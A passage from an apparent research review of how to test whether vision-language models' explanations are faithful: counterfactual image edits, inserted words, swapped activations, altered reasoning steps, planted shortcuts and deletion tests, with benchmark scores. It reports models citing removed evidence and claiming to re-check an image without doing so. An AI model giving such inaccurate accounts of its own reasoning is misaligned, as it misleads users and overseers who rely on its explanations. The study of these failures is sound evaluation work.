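These limits are loose. If a traffic light covers 5% of an image, an edit could pass after changing 1% of the image inside the light's outline and 28% elsewhere. The rule also measures only where the image changed, so a light that turned blue instead of green could pass. In practice, across 128 edits, the software's results matched one annotator's judgments on 89.8% and a second annotator's on 95.3%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%.

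For edit i, the judge sets answer consistency, ACᵢ, to 1 if the new answer fits the edited image and to 0 if it doesn't. Explanation faithfulness, EFᵢ, is 1 if the new explanation relies on evidence that is still valid. The counterfactual consistency score (CCS) multiplies the two and averages over the k edits:

CCSᵢ = ACᵢ × EFᵢ

CCS = (CCS₁ + … + CCSₖ) / k

A model that corrects its answer but still cites the removed evidence gets 0 for that edit. If it passes the other edit, its score for the explanation is 0.5.

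### When the answer may stay the same

The two versions differ most in what should happen to the answer after an edit. In the 2025 version, changing a concept that the explanation cites as decisive "must induce a predictable change in the output". This requirement assumes that the cited evidence is necessary, which is wrong when the image contains redundant evidence.

Suppose a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights but the image still shows a car. Keeping the same answer would count against the model under the 2025 criterion, but is correct under the 2026 version. If the new explanation cites the tyres and windscreen, the model gets 1 for the answer, 1 for the explanation and 1 overall. If it still cites the headlights, the model gets 1 for the answer but 0 for the explanation, and so 0 overall. Changing the answer to "boat"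 would also give 0 overall, because the remaining evidence still shows a car.

The new rule is fairer, but it lets some inaccurate explanations pass. For example, the model might recognise the car from its windscreen alone and mention headlights only because cars usually have them. After the edit, it would still answer "car" and could pass by no longer mentioning the headlights, even though they never affected its answer. An image of only the headlights would show whether they were enough for the model to answer "car".

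When an explanation cites two concepts, the editor makes the second edit to the already edited image. In one driving scene, the editor turned a red traffic light green, then replaced a grey car with a person holding a red bicycle. If a model's answer changed only after the second edit, applying that edit to the original image would show whether it was enough by itself.

### Scores for six models

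The 2026 benchmark has 300 image-question pairs. Of these, 160 are everyday photos with questions that require general knowledge (OK-VQA), 80 are driving scenes (DriveLM), and 60 concern the positions and orientations of objects in three dimensions (3DSRBench). The table gives the average CCS, where 1 would mean that a model passed every edit:

| Model | All | Everyday photos | Driving | 3D questions |
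|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

All six models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

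Every model did worse on explanations than on answers. After the first edit, 71% of Gemini's answers and 61% of its explanations fitted the new image. For Gemma, the figures were 62% and 46%. Some models therefore updated the answer while still citing evidence that the editor had removed or changed.

Small differences between models' scores mean little, because the scores also depend on the language model that extracts the concepts and judges the replies. Replacing Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.2 in both roles lowered Gemini's score from 0.60 to 0.54, or from 0.61 to 0.53 with a different image editor. Changing only the image editor changed the score by about 0.01. Because one language model did both jobs, the comparison doesn't show whether the concepts or the judging caused the drop.

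The 2025 results had the same problem. Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 everyday photos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.67, when judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same company. When Qwen3-235B was the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.56.

Human judgments support the automatic scoring better than these shifts might suggest. In the 2026 study, two annotators scored Gemini's replies to the edited images, and both could give a score in 100 cases. They agreed in 88 of these, and the automatic score matched theirs in 83 of the 88 (94.3%). When the 12 cases in which the annotators disagreed are included, all three scores matched in 83% of cases.

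### What a pass or a failure shows

A failure suggests that the model's reply doesn't match the evidence it cites, but a model that passes may still have a mismatch that these particular edits didn't reveal.

A model can also fail for reasons other than an unfaithful explanation. In one test, a model identified a sport as rugby from the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described an oval ball. It may have relied on what it expected to see or misperceived the new ball.

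Edited images can be hard even when a model doesn't have to explain anything. Qwen3-VL-8B counted vehicles' wheel axles with 69.0% accuracy on a small set of original images and 34.5% on edited versions. Trouble seeing the edits might also explain part of the low scores on 3D questions.

The judge adds another source of error because it doesn't receive either image. It compares the written edit instructions with the model's replies and treats the edits as having been made. If the model still reports tyres after an edit meant to remove them, the judge can't check whether any remain.

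The test also starts from what the explanation cites, so it can miss a shortcut that the model leaves out. A model that relied on the hospital marker in an X-ray but cited only the lungs might pass, because no edit would target the marker. Finally, the test edits only images, so for the parking question it could change the sign but not the word "Sunday" in the driver's message.

### Adding words and rebuilding the text

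Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, had already developed two tests for text. The first looks for influential words that an explanation leaves out. It inserts words into the input until the model's answer changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions any of them. With x for the original input, x′ for the input with the added words and f for the model's answer, an explanation fails if

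f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the explanation of f(x′) mentions none of the added words.

In one example, the model had to judge how a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument relates to the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning the description neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

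Atanasova and colleagues tested four types of explanation model, all built on a small language model called T5-base. They inserted words chosen by a trained editor, as well as random adjectives and adverbs. For the type with the most failures on each dataset, the test found a failure in 37% of cases when the task was judging how two sentences relate, 59% for answering common-sense questions and 52% for choosing which of two sentences makes no sense. These figures depend on how well the search finds words that change the answer, and they concern explanations of the altered inputs, so they don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall.

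The second test checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient by turning the explanation into a new input and seeing whether the model still gives the same answer. In one case, a model's explanation for a "neutral" answer was that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave the model only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implied the second, which contradicted its explanation.

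In the task of judging how two sentences relate, the second test found failures in up to 9.7% of all cases, but it could build a new input for fewer than half of them. In the task of choosing the sentence that makes no sense, it could build a new input for every case and found failures in up to 40.3%. The researchers found no reliable way to build inputs from explanations for the common-sense questions.

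A model could pass the first test by repeating the whole input in its explanation. Even a more specific explanation may be consistent with the model's answers without describing how the model reached them. The title of *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) refers to this distinction.

The first test could easily extend to an image with text. Suppose we add "I have a resident's permit" to the driver's message and leave the photo unchanged. If the answer changes to "yes" but the explanation cites only the sign, the explanation omits the words that changed the answer.

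### Training an explainer with swapped activations

The tests so far check explanations after a model has written them. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a separate explainer to follow a classifier's internal calculations. The explainer is meant for classifiers that choose from fixed labels and can't write explanations themselves.

The classifier first combines the image and text into one vector, and its final layers turn that vector into a label. CAuSE passes the same vector to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes an explanation. During training, another network condenses the language model's output into a new vector, and a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts a label from it. Training has four goals:

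- The explanation should resemble one written by a person, or by GPT-4o for the meme dataset, which had no human explanations.
- The copy should predict the same label as the original classifier.
- The copy's weights should stay close to the original's.
- The copy and the original should respond in the same way when the researchers swap some of their internal values.

The last goal uses a technique called interchange intervention. The researchers run one example through both networks and record the values of some neurons. They then run a second example but replace those neurons' values with the recorded ones. In the paper's illustration, the original gives the first label a probability of 56% after the swap, and the copy gives it 36%. Training reduces such differences. Each training step swaps a random 20% of the neurons, so over time training covers nearly all of them.

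Matching responses to swaps is a stronger requirement than matching labels, because two networks can give the same label for different reasons. But the swaps take place in the two sets of final layers, so they don't test whether a word such as "clouds" in the explanation corresponds to anything the classifier used. After training, the researchers discard the copy and keep only the part that writes explanations.

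They evaluate the explainer with CCMR, an F1 score from 0 to 100 that measures how well the explainer agrees with the classifier on edited test examples. For each test example, they find the most similar example that the classifier labels differently. They then change the first example's internal vector until the classifier gives it that other label, and check whether the explainer does too.

An explainer sometimes produces text that contains none of the possible labels, and CCMR leaves these cases out. A composite score corrects for this by combining CCMR with the percentage of usable explanations, G:

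composite CCMR = 2 × CCMR × G / (CCMR + G)

Accounting for the share of usable explanations can reverse a result. On offensive memes, with a classifier that combines CLIP with a fusion layer, a version trained only to imitate written explanations had a CCMR of 83.0, compared with 55.4 for CAuSE. But only 10.2% of its explanations were usable, compared with 50.1% for CAuSE, so its composite score was 18.2, compared with 52.7 for CAuSE.

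Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested four classifiers on three datasets: the memes, questions about photos, and photo-sentence pairs. CAuSE had the highest composite score in 10 of the 12 combinations, beating the imitation-only version and another version also trained to predict the classifier's labels. The best alternative scored higher for FLAVA on memes (45.2 to CAuSE's 25.1) and for VisualBERT on photo-sentence pairs (68.9 to 63.8). CAuSE adds both the swaps and the weight matching, so the comparison doesn't show how much the swaps contributed.

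A larger problem is that CCMR compares only labels. An explainer could write "yes, because of the clouds" for every photo that the classifier labels "yes" and still get a perfect score. CCMR usefully measures whether the explainer follows the classifier's decisions, but it doesn't test the evidence that the explanation cites.

In one example, the classifier was asked whether a storm was going on in a photo. It answered yes, and CAuSE gave the explanation "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that this may reveal a shortcut, since the human explanation mentions dark clouds, but they didn't test it. Converting the photo to colour, or making photos of calm weather black and white, would show whether the lack of colour affected the answer.

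Two annotators rated 150 explanations from 1 to 5 and found those from CAuSE about as useful as those from the imitation-only version. CAuSE scored 2.49 against 2.29 for how well the explanations justified the classifier's answers, and 2.79 against 3.09 for fluency. It sometimes gave no reason, as in "This meme is offensive". It needs access to the classifier's internal vectors, a set of written explanations, and new training for each classifier and dataset.

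### Changing the steps in a model's reasoning

Some newer models crop the image to zoom in on parts of it while they reason. Researchers can change one step of this reasoning and let the model continue. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner.

They changed the text and the crops separately. For the text, GPT-4o inserted one mistake that favoured a wrong answer, such as the wrong colour for an object. For the crops, they substituted another part of the image that had almost no overlap with the original crop. They then measured the change in accuracy:

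text effect = accuracy with changed text − original accuracy

visual effect = accuracy with changed crops − original accuracy

In a separate test, GPT-4o judged whether the original crops supported the model's answer. It also tried to answer the question from the crops alone, to see whether they were sufficient. The table gives the results on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large images. The last column is a model that Liu and colleagues trained to choose better crops:

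| | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 89.0% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Text effect (percentage points) | −13.1 | −8.2 | −17.8 |
| Visual effect (percentage points) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Crops that supported the answer | 50.0% | 26.2% | 61.3% |
| Crops sufficient for a correct answer | 59.4% | 41.0% | 75.9% |

The answers from DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner rarely depended on the models' crops, even though the crops look like evidence to a person reading the reasoning. For both models, the visual effects were small enough to be due to chance. Both answered correctly far more often than their crops alone would have allowed, and replacing the crops with noise or masking the important object also made little difference.

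The models may still have used the image, since they had all of it and it may have contained everything they needed. The text could also have already described the relevant object, making the crop redundant.

The two changes weren't equally strong either. The mistake in the text pointed to a specific wrong answer, while the wrong crop usually only removed evidence for the right one. A closer comparison would edit the crop to show the wrong colour given in the text.

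Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which rewards models for using crops whether or not the crops are useful. They gave their new model an extra reward when another model could answer correctly from the new model's crops alone, and the reward was larger for smaller crops. Without the preference for small crops, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice.

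The new training made crops more useful, which is partly expected because it rewarded useful crops. The visual effect also grew, and on V* Bench it was unlikely to be due to chance, but it remained much smaller than the text effect. On two sets of very high-resolution images, the average visual effects were −0.6 and −1.7 points, and both could have been due to chance. More faithful reasoning by these measures didn't consistently go with higher accuracy.

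*See2Think* (2026) similarly compares correct and corrupted intermediate images. It separates whether an image shows what the model intended from whether the model then uses it. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) also tests whether evidence supports the right answer. In its example, a boy holds a blue umbrella and a woman holds a red one. A close-up of the red umbrella should make "red" more likely if the question is about the woman, but not if it is about the boy. A test that only checked whether the close-up changed the output would miss this difference.

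Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, compared visual and written evidence more evenly. They put one false statement, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning. Either the image or a written description of the scene contradicted the statement. They tested ten models and counted only questions that each model could answer correctly without the false statement.

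On everyday photos, the models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time when they had the image and 86% when they had the description. A neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94%, so the errors did not come mainly from adding a sentence. Uncertainty about the image was not the main cause either, since models recovered only 47.5% of the time on average even on questions they had originally answered with a probability above 99%. Recovery ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B. Recovery from images was higher on charts (69%) and images of maths problems (78%) than on everyday photos.

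Models may also write that they are checking the image again when they aren't. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by swapping the image after a model makes such a statement. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, because it mostly continued from what it had already written. Models' use of the image returned almost to normal when a user explicitly asked them to look again, so they were able to use the new image, but their own statements didn't make them do so.

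## Checking explanation methods on models with known reliance

Editing the evidence can test an explanation of a single answer. Choosing between explanation methods is harder, because they often disagree and there is usually no independent record of what the model relied on. Hasić and colleagues compared several methods on one image-text classifier. The average share of credit given to the image was 77.3% with Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, 51.6% with KernelSHAP, 35.4% with MM-SHAP, 4.8% with their own method and 2.0% with InterSHAP. They could tell which figures were wrong only because they had trained the classifier on a task that required only the text.

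A second test doesn't always settle such a dispute. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes two tests that ranked heatmaps differently, and concludes that only independent ground truth could show whether one of the tests was flawed.

### Training for one modality and planting shortcuts

One remedy is to train a model to need a particular modality. Hasić and colleagues paired coloured handwritten digits with text records that each contained a number. They chose the digit and the number independently, so neither predicted the other. They trained one classifier to identify the digit in the image, another to identify the number in the text, and a third to identify both. Test accuracies were 95.4%, 100% and 95.0%, respectively. A classifier that ignored the image could have identified the digit correctly only about 10% of the time, so the first one must rely on the image.

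This shows which modality should get the most credit, but not exactly how much. The comparison also covers only the two classifiers that needed one modality, so it doesn't check whether any method measures the interaction correctly. It uses 100 inputs for each classifier.

The other remedy is to plant a shortcut at a known place, so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark of this kind. Hasić and colleagues planted three shortcuts:

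- a marker of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of 2% of the digit images, which meant "0"
- a line beginning "Site:" in 2% of the text records, which gave away the digit
- the hospital marker RVS on the X-rays in 6% of 2,182 studies, which meant "abnormal"

A classifier may not learn a planted shortcut, in which case an explanation method would be right to give the shortcut no credit. Hasić and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on inputs where the shortcut contradicted the other evidence, such as a 7 with the marker for 0. The classifiers followed the corner marker in 83% of cases, the "Site:" line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. The researchers kept only these cases. Even before this filtering, the samples were small, with 15 inputs per digit group and 10 per X-ray group.

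### How five methods compare

The comparison includes EAGLE, which *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced to find the image regions behind a model's words. The detection score in the table (AUROC) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen shortcut case as more unusual than a randomly chosen case without a shortcut, so 0.5 is chance. The location score is the area shared by the shortcut and the highlighted region, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

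| | Counterfactual Modality Attribution | InterSHAP | EAGLE | KernelSHAP | MM-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right modality, image classifier | 100% | 100% | 67.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |
| Right modality, text classifier | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 40.0% | 97.0% |
| Detection, digits | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.438 |
| Detection, X-rays | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.655 | 0.360 |
| Location, corner marker | 0.97 | – | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
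| Location, "Site:" line | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Location, hospital marker | 0.84 | – | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

InterSHAP was as good as Hasić and colleagues' method at identifying which modality the model relied on, and almost as good at detecting shortcuts. It is much faster because it doesn't search for edits. But it treats each modality as a single piece, so it can't show which part of the image or text mattered. An audit could screen every case with InterSHAP and search for edits only in the suspicious ones.

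The newer method clearly improves on the others only in locating image shortcuts, since EAGLE matched it on the text shortcut. MultiViz, the next-best method for images, scored 0.56 on the corner marker and 0.15 on the hospital marker. Some of this gap may come from the size of the image pieces. If MM-SHAP cut a standard digit image of 28 by 28 pixels into its usual 16 patches, each patch would cover 49 pixels and the marker only 9. Picking the right patch would then score only 0.18 (9/49), close to MM-SHAP's actual 0.16.

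The first two rows show why a benchmark needs both an image classifier and a text classifier. KernelSHAP looks almost perfect on the image classifier and MM-SHAP looks good on the text classifier, but each usually picks the wrong modality for the other classifier. With only one classifier, a method could score well by favouring that classifier's modality regardless of the model.

Hasić and colleagues also damaged one modality in steps of 10% and found that its share fell towards zero. This is weaker evidence because the formula assigns a completely damaged modality a share of zero, whatever the model does.

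### Ranking unusual cases for review

The detection scores come from comparing each case with the model's usual behaviour. Hasić and colleagues compute a profile for each case, consisting of the signed image effect, text effect and interaction. They do the same for a reference group of 200 digit examples or 100 X-ray studies, and rescale the three numbers so that each varies by a similar amount across the group. A case is unusual if its profile is far from the 25th-closest profile in the group. Its rank is:

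rank = (1 + number of reference cases at least as unusual) / (size of reference group + 1)

If 4 of 100 reference cases are at least as unusual as a new X-ray, the X-ray's rank is 5/101, or about 5%. A reviewer who flags every case with a rank of 10% or less would flag this one.

The planted shortcuts changed the profiles a lot. Without the hospital marker, the average shares for X-ray cases were 19% image and 72% text. With it, they were 78% image and 16% text. The table gives the percentage of cases flagged at two thresholds:

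| | 10% threshold | 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with corner marker | 100% | 100% |
| Digits with "Site:" line | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays with hospital marker | 100% | 100% |
| Digits without a shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 4.4% |
| X-rays without a shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 6.7% |

The zero false alarms are limited evidence because they come from only 15 digits and 10 X-rays. If the true false-alarm rate for X-rays were 10%, there would still be a 35% or so chance of seeing none in ten. The threshold doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate either, because it is set using the same reference group that defines what is normal.

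This ranking can miss a common shortcut. The reference groups contained only four examples of each shortcut, so most of a shortcut case's 25 closest neighbours had to be ordinary cases. If 30 of the 100 reference X-rays had carried the hospital marker, all 25 of the closest neighbours of a new case with the marker could have shared the shortcut, making the case look typical. In the extreme case, a model that never used the X-rays, only the reports, would never look unusual for doing so.

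A legitimate case can also have an unusual profile. If a patient's report is nearly empty, a model that normally relies on reports may have to use the X-ray, and the resulting profile could resemble one produced by the hospital marker. An unusual profile is therefore a reason to look at the counterfactual edit. Removing a hospital marker or a patch of diseased lung might flip the answer, but only reliance on the marker is clearly a shortcut.

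### Shortcuts that need both modalities

A model can also use both the image and the text and still take a shortcut. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One learned from grids with extra red squares in the wrong places, so it had to check positions. In the other model's training grids, every red square was in the right place, so it could take the shortcut of counting all the red squares.

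The shortcut model correctly answered every question about its own kind of grid but only 49% of questions about the other kind. On sparse grids of the other kind, its accuracy was 8% for counting questions that specified both colour and shape and involved two reference objects. It still correctly answered every question that asked only about one kind of object, such as whether there was a red circle. These results are good evidence that it had learned to ignore position.

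The explanation methods didn't expose the difference between the two models. MultiViz's heatmaps placed about 44% of their weight on the relevant objects for both. MultiSHAP's heatmaps were more convincing for the shortcut model, despite its worse reasoning, with 69% of their weight on those objects compared with 62% for the other model.

Belsare and colleagues also criticise InterSHAP because its interaction score fell from 0.921 to 0.629 as counting questions went from one reference object to three. They argue that the score should rise because harder questions require more interaction. This criticism is less convincing, because knowing a model's rule isn't enough to determine the interaction's *share*, which can fall if the other contributions grow. They also object that EMAP, an older method, attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. But that model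 needed the question to identify which shapes to count and the image to count them, so a large interaction may be correct.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Models with known reliance take work to build, so most papers test explanations on ordinary models. A deletion test removes pieces of the input, starting with the ones the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly, so a low average is better. An insertion test starts from a reference input and restores the highest-ranked pieces first, so a high average is better.

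Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.9 based on an X-ray showing a hazy patch and some ribs, and notes containing the words "cough" and "Tuesday". Removing the patch lowers the probability by 0.4, removing "cough" lowers it by 0.3, and removing the ribs or "Tuesday" has no effect. If an explanation ranks the patch first and "cough" second, removing the pieces in that order gives probabilities of 0.9 (before any removal), 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.40. The explanation passes because this is lower than the average of 0.55 for random orders.

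Now suppose that either the patch or "cough" is enough for 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.2 only when both are gone:

| Order of removal | Separate evidence | Redundant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, "cough", ribs, "Tuesday" | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Patch, ribs, "Tuesday", "cough" | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average of all orders | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The explanation in the second row correctly ranks the patch first but puts "cough" last. It still does slightly better than chance with separate evidence, but it does worse than chance with redundant evidence, even though the patch alone is sufficient for the answer. An insertion test would give this order the best possible score, because restoring the patch immediately brings the probability back to 0.9. Reporting both tests therefore helps separate necessary evidence from sufficient evidence.

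Deleting only from the image makes the problem worse, because "cough" alone keeps the probability at 0.9 and every heatmap gets the same result. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports results for image tokens alone and for image and text tokens ranked together, so readers can detect this kind of redundancy. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports separate scores for image and text explanations.

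When a model writes sentences, damaging the image could change what it writes. *Tracing the Evidence* therefore keeps the original response fixed and measures how probable it remains. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) does the same but removes only 10%, 20% or 30% of the image, because larger deletions can produce images unlike any in the model's training data. *Saliency-R1* (2026) removes 5%, 15% and 30%, and rescales the results using those for a blank image and the original as fixed points. Because of these differences, scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The direction of the scores can also differ, since *DEX-AR* (2026) treats a higher deletion score as better.

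### When the test favours a method

Both the explanation method and the deletion test have to replace the pieces they remove, and a method has an advantage when the test uses the same reference as the replacement. Suppose blacking out the ribs lowers the probability of "pneumonia" only because no X-ray in the model's training data had a black square there. A method that blacks out patches will rank the ribs as important, and a deletion test that also blacks them out will wrongly support that ranking.

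*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of reference can determine which explanation method performs best, even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Setting a pixel to zero subtracts its weight times its value from the model's score, so methods that take the value into account, such as Input×Gradient, perform best. Adding noise to the pixel changes the score by its weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's original value, so methods based on the weight alone perform best.

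The setup of a deletion test can greatly change how explanation methods rank. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran deletion tests on image classifiers in 40 ways, varying the model, the reference and the size of the pieces. They got 17 different rankings of the same explanation methods when removing the most important pieces first and 23 when removing the least important first, so a researcher could choose a test that favors a particular method.

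Blücher and colleagues confirmed that Shapley values did best when the test used the same reference as the method. Matching references didn't account for all of their success, because Shapley values with the least favourable reference still scored 0.40, ahead of the best other method at 0.35. Each score is the difference between the results of removing the least important pieces first and removing the most important first. Using this difference reduced the 17 and 23 rankings to 7, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the redundant example, the order that starts with the patch and ends with "cough" averages 0.76 in either direction, so it scores zero, the same as a random order.

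Qin and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison of methods for image-text models by using the same image pieces and masking for LEMON and DIME, though they ran MM-SHAP with its own recommended settings. When CLIP answered questions about photos, the deletion scores (higher is better) were 1.28 for DIME, 1.10 for LEMON and 0.76 for MM-SHAP. The standard deviations across examples were all above 2.5, so the ranking is a weak guide to which method would do best on any one question.

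EAGLE has a more direct advantage on insertion and deletion tests because its search optimizes nearly the same two things they measure. It looks for regions that keep the model's words probable when only those regions remain and make them improbable when those regions are removed. Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beat earlier methods on image captions by an average of 20.0% on insertion and 13.4% on deletion, which is mainly evidence that its search worked. In Hasić and colleagues' benchmark, where the location of the shortcut was independent of any search, EAGLE's overlap with the image shortcuts was only 0.11 and 0.07. The models and settings differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on insertion and deletion alone.

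### Random edits and randomized models

Any damage to an input can lower a score, so a deletion result should be compared with the result of random edits of the same size. For image-text models, the random edits should remove the same number of patches and the same number of words, because a word and a patch may have very different effects. In Blücher and colleagues' tests, random orders consistently beat established explanation methods when the reference made the images hardest for the model to recognise, but without the random orders, the tests would still have ranked one of those methods best.

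*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a stricter control that masks random pixels within the area the explanation selected, to test whether the order within that area matters. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends adding the best order that a search can find, to show how much the explanation's order could have been improved. Qin and colleagues compared LEMON's heatmaps with areas that radiologists had marked on X-rays. As a control, they shifted each marked area to random positions. The heatmaps' contrast at the true position was a median of 2.3 standard deviations above the average for the shifted positions.

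Random edits don't remove every source of error. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area can give the model information. Removing every pixel of a dog, for example, leaves a dog-shaped hole that removing random pixels would not. Insertion tests have a related weakness. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike natural ones, so much of the score reflects how the model handles strange inputs.

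Sarpong and Commey describe another control, which replaces a model's trained weights with random values. The explanation should then change substantially, because the model has lost what it learned. Some popular heatmap methods, including guided backpropagation, failed this check. A similar check trains the model on shuffled labels. A faithful method must pass both, but passing does not prove that a method is faithful, since it could respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong evidence.

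The result also depends on how researchers measure the change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one method's heatmaps before and after randomization looked almost unchanged by cosine similarity (0.963), but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar conflict for KernelSHAP and LIME, the method that LEMON extends. The ranking of the pixels changed, but the heatmaps kept the same outlines because both methods divide the image into regions before running the model.

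For an image-text model, this check should cover the heatmap, the word weights and the modality shares separately. A method might give most of the credit to the image simply because the input has more image patches than words. Such a method could produce a new heatmap for the random model but almost the same modality shares.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary models

A method's failure to find a planted shortcut is more informative than its success. Hasić and colleagues' image shortcuts are small and sharply defined, and the classifiers clearly followed them in every case the researchers kept. A method that misses these is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut. Finding them doesn't show that a method could detect a shortcut spread across the whole image, such as the brightness typical of a particular X-ray machine. A search that edits small windows might never remove such a shortcut completely.

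Natural shortcuts can also overlap with valid evidence. A cough is a real symptom of pneumonia, but a model might give it too much weight because it often appeared with the diagnosis in training. Removing "cough" should lower the score somewhat, but there is no single correct result. The planted markers avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the digit or the disease. As Belsare and colleagues acknowledge, their grids are also far simpler than photos.

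The models differ too. Hasić and colleagues' classifiers combine the language model Gemma 3 4B with a small added network that chooses a label, and each was trained for its benchmark. On the commercial model they tested, text shares tended to be larger for longer case descriptions, with a correlation of 0.36. They take this as a sign that their method measured the shift correctly, but the true shares for that model are unknown.

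Researchers who can retrain the model they want to audit could plant several shortcuts in a copy of it, including faint, widespread and common ones, and measure which ones each explanation method finds. The results would apply most directly to the copy, but the images, the text and most of the model would be the same as in the audit. A company's customers usually can't retrain its model, so they have to edit the inputs instead and compare the effects with those of random edits.

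## Measuring reliance on images and text across a dataset

An explanation of one decision can show that a hospital marker changed one patient's diagnosis, but not how often the model ignores X-rays. To compare two models, or to find out whether a benchmark tests vision at all, researchers need to measure reliance over hundreds or thousands of cases. The result is an average, which can hide large differences between cases. A model that uses images a little in every case can get the same average as one that depends on them completely in a few cases and never in the others.

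### Shuffling one modality

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, measure reliance on images by giving each question the image from a randomly chosen example and recording how far accuracy falls:

image score = accuracy with the right images − accuracy with shuffled images

The method uses five random replacement images per example, and shuffles the questions in the same way to get a question score. The model LXMERT was 69.0% accurate on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photos. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with shuffled images and 27.4% with shuffled questions. These drops give scores of 32.5 points for images and 41.6 for questions.

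The raw score depends on how often a random replacement supports the right answer. Suppose half of all patients have pneumonia and a model diagnoses them perfectly from X-rays alone. After shuffling, about half the patients receive an X-ray with the same diagnosis as their own, so accuracy falls only to 50%. Gat and colleagues correct for this by dividing the score by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In this example, the corrected score is 50 / (100 − 50), or 100%. They also offer a version for comparing models on the same task, which divides the score by the model's own accuracy. That version gives this model 50 / 100, or 50%, although it uses only the X-ray.

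*SHAPE* (2022) identifies a related problem. Replacements from examples with the same label and those with other labels push the score in opposite directions, and the average can hide both effects. For instance, replacing a pneumonia patient's X-ray with a clearer one from another pneumonia patient could correct a wrong diagnosis, which would cancel the harm done by substituting a healthy patient's X-ray in another case.

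Averaging over different kinds of question can hide even more. Gat and colleagues tested CSS, a method that trains a model on counterfactual examples by masking important objects or words and changing the correct answer. They used VQA-CP, a dataset whose most common answers differ between training and testing:

| Questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled images | Image score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
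| All | 57.9% | 36.5% | 21.4 |
| Yes/no | 83.1% | 82.5% | 0.6 |
| Number | 51.3% | 44.5% | 6.8 |
| Other | 46.5% | 10.1% | 36.4 |

The model almost never needed the right image to answer yes/no questions, which were also the questions it answered best, even though its overall score suggests moderate use of images.

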